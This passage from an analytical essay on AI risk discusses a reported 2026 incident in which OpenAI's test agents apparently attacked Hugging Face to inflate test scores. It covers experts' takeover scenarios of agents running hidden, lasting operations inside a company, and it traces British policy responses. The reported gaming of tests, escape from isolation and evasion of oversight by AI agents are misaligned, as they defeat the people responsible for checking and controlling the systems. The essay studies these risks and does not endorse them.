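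Specialists disagree about how strong this evidence is. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. She thinks that within about six months agents could be capable of running a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and could then draw in newer models as the company relied on them more. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, and she cautions that the next group might not give such a clear warning.

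Readers of her post asked how such an operation would lead to AI taking over the world, and why OpenAI had not simply cut the test machines off from the internet. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, objected to popular accounts that described the agents as "civilisations" whose members sacrificed themselves. Such language can make a search for test scores sound like a rebellion. Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack, but the lack of it does not explain why so many agents joined in once they had the chance.

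Cotra and Haldar disagree about how much more likely such an incident is if the graver danger is real. Suppose a planner had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control this century at 1%. If an incident like this one is ten times as likely in a world heading for that catastrophe as in a world that isn't, the estimate should rise to about 9%. If it is only twice as likely, because poorly isolated agents would misbehave in either world, the estimate should rise to about 2%. Cotra's view is closer to the first case and Haldar's to the second. Either increase would raise AI's position in a ranking but wouldn't justify treating catastrophe as certain.

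The technology newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to reveal so much detail, so the public might have learned far less. This supports Casper and colleagues' case for disclosure rules. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that investigates its failures openly may look more dangerous than one that says little, as Microsoft did in 2023.

### How governments and the public responded

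Political attention to extreme AI risks rose, fell, then rose again. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, but by the Paris summit of 2025, policymakers had moved away from existential risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued that this change was right for the time being, because resources were limited and other AI risks were more urgent. It also urged policymakers to keep studying existential risk.

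In early July 2026, before the public knew about the break-in, the British government published five AI scenarios for officials to test their policies against (Aldane, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). This is a form of robust decision-making, which does not require officials to agree on a single probability. Later that month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appointed Kanishka Narayan as the first AI minister in the Cabinet and set up an AI taskforce reporting directly to him (Verdantix, *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*, 2026). Burnham was reorganising several departments at the time, so these changes are only weak evidence that he was responding to the break-in.

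The measures of 12 October are better evidence. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) names loss of control, in which AI systems evade human oversight, as a risk to essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The government said it would consider stronger protections through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It also began planning how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. As recently as July, officials had classed AI as a chronic risk.

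The October announcement consists mostly of promises to investigate. The results it includes are for a familiar threat, cyberattacks. Two trials of AI in cyber defence had already helped to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems. This division of work is defensible because officials can repair known weaknesses now, while they are still learning what a loss of control would look like.

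The government will also look at how organisations could report near misses, which are the closest thing to a record of a threat that has never fully happened. Suppose that one agent escape in a thousand would cause a disaster, a figure that would remain a guess even with reporting. A country with 20 escapes a year would then have a disaster once every 50 years on average, but it could learn within a few years whether escapes were becoming more common. Officials would also need to know how many agents were in use, because a rising count might only mean that companies were running more of them. The count might also rise only because companies were reporting more honestly.

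By December the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) was advising Burnham's government on how to manage the risks of AI. The think tank specialises in how government works, so its interest suggests that AI risk had become a matter of ordinary administration as well as science policy.

Public concern rose before most of this evidence existed. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT, so direct experience and news coverage probably mattered more than any measurement of harm. Being concerned about AI also didn't necessarily mean ranking it above other risks. In a 2023 survey of Americans by the research group Rethink Priorities, a majority of respondents agreed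 with the statement on extinction, but very few picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, and nuclear war was the most common choice.

### The judgement of 2015 in hindsight

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of when roughly human-level AI would arrive. Assuming it would arrive either within twenty years or in the later period he considered, the median estimate implied about an 18% chance of the earlier arrival. He still leaned slightly towards more work on the early scenario, which he feared people would be unprepared for.

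The twenty years do not end until 2035, but AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, and the early scenario now looks much more likely than it did. The 18% estimate may still have been reasonable, since events with that probability should happen nearly one time in five, but this progress is evidence against treating 18% as zero.

The events of 2026 are a better test of his worry about preparation. A leading company missed an attack by its own agents, no law required it to publish the details, and Britain was only starting to plan for such incidents. People could have found these gaps beforehand by asking, as with Britain's lack of plans for a SARS outbreak.

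It is less clear what more money in 2015 would have achieved. Nobody could have designed monitoring for language-model agents then, because they did not exist. As Ord had argued, early work on a distant threat is better used to recruit people and choose a direction. The independent investigators of the July attack came from METR and Redwood Research, neither of which existed in 2015.
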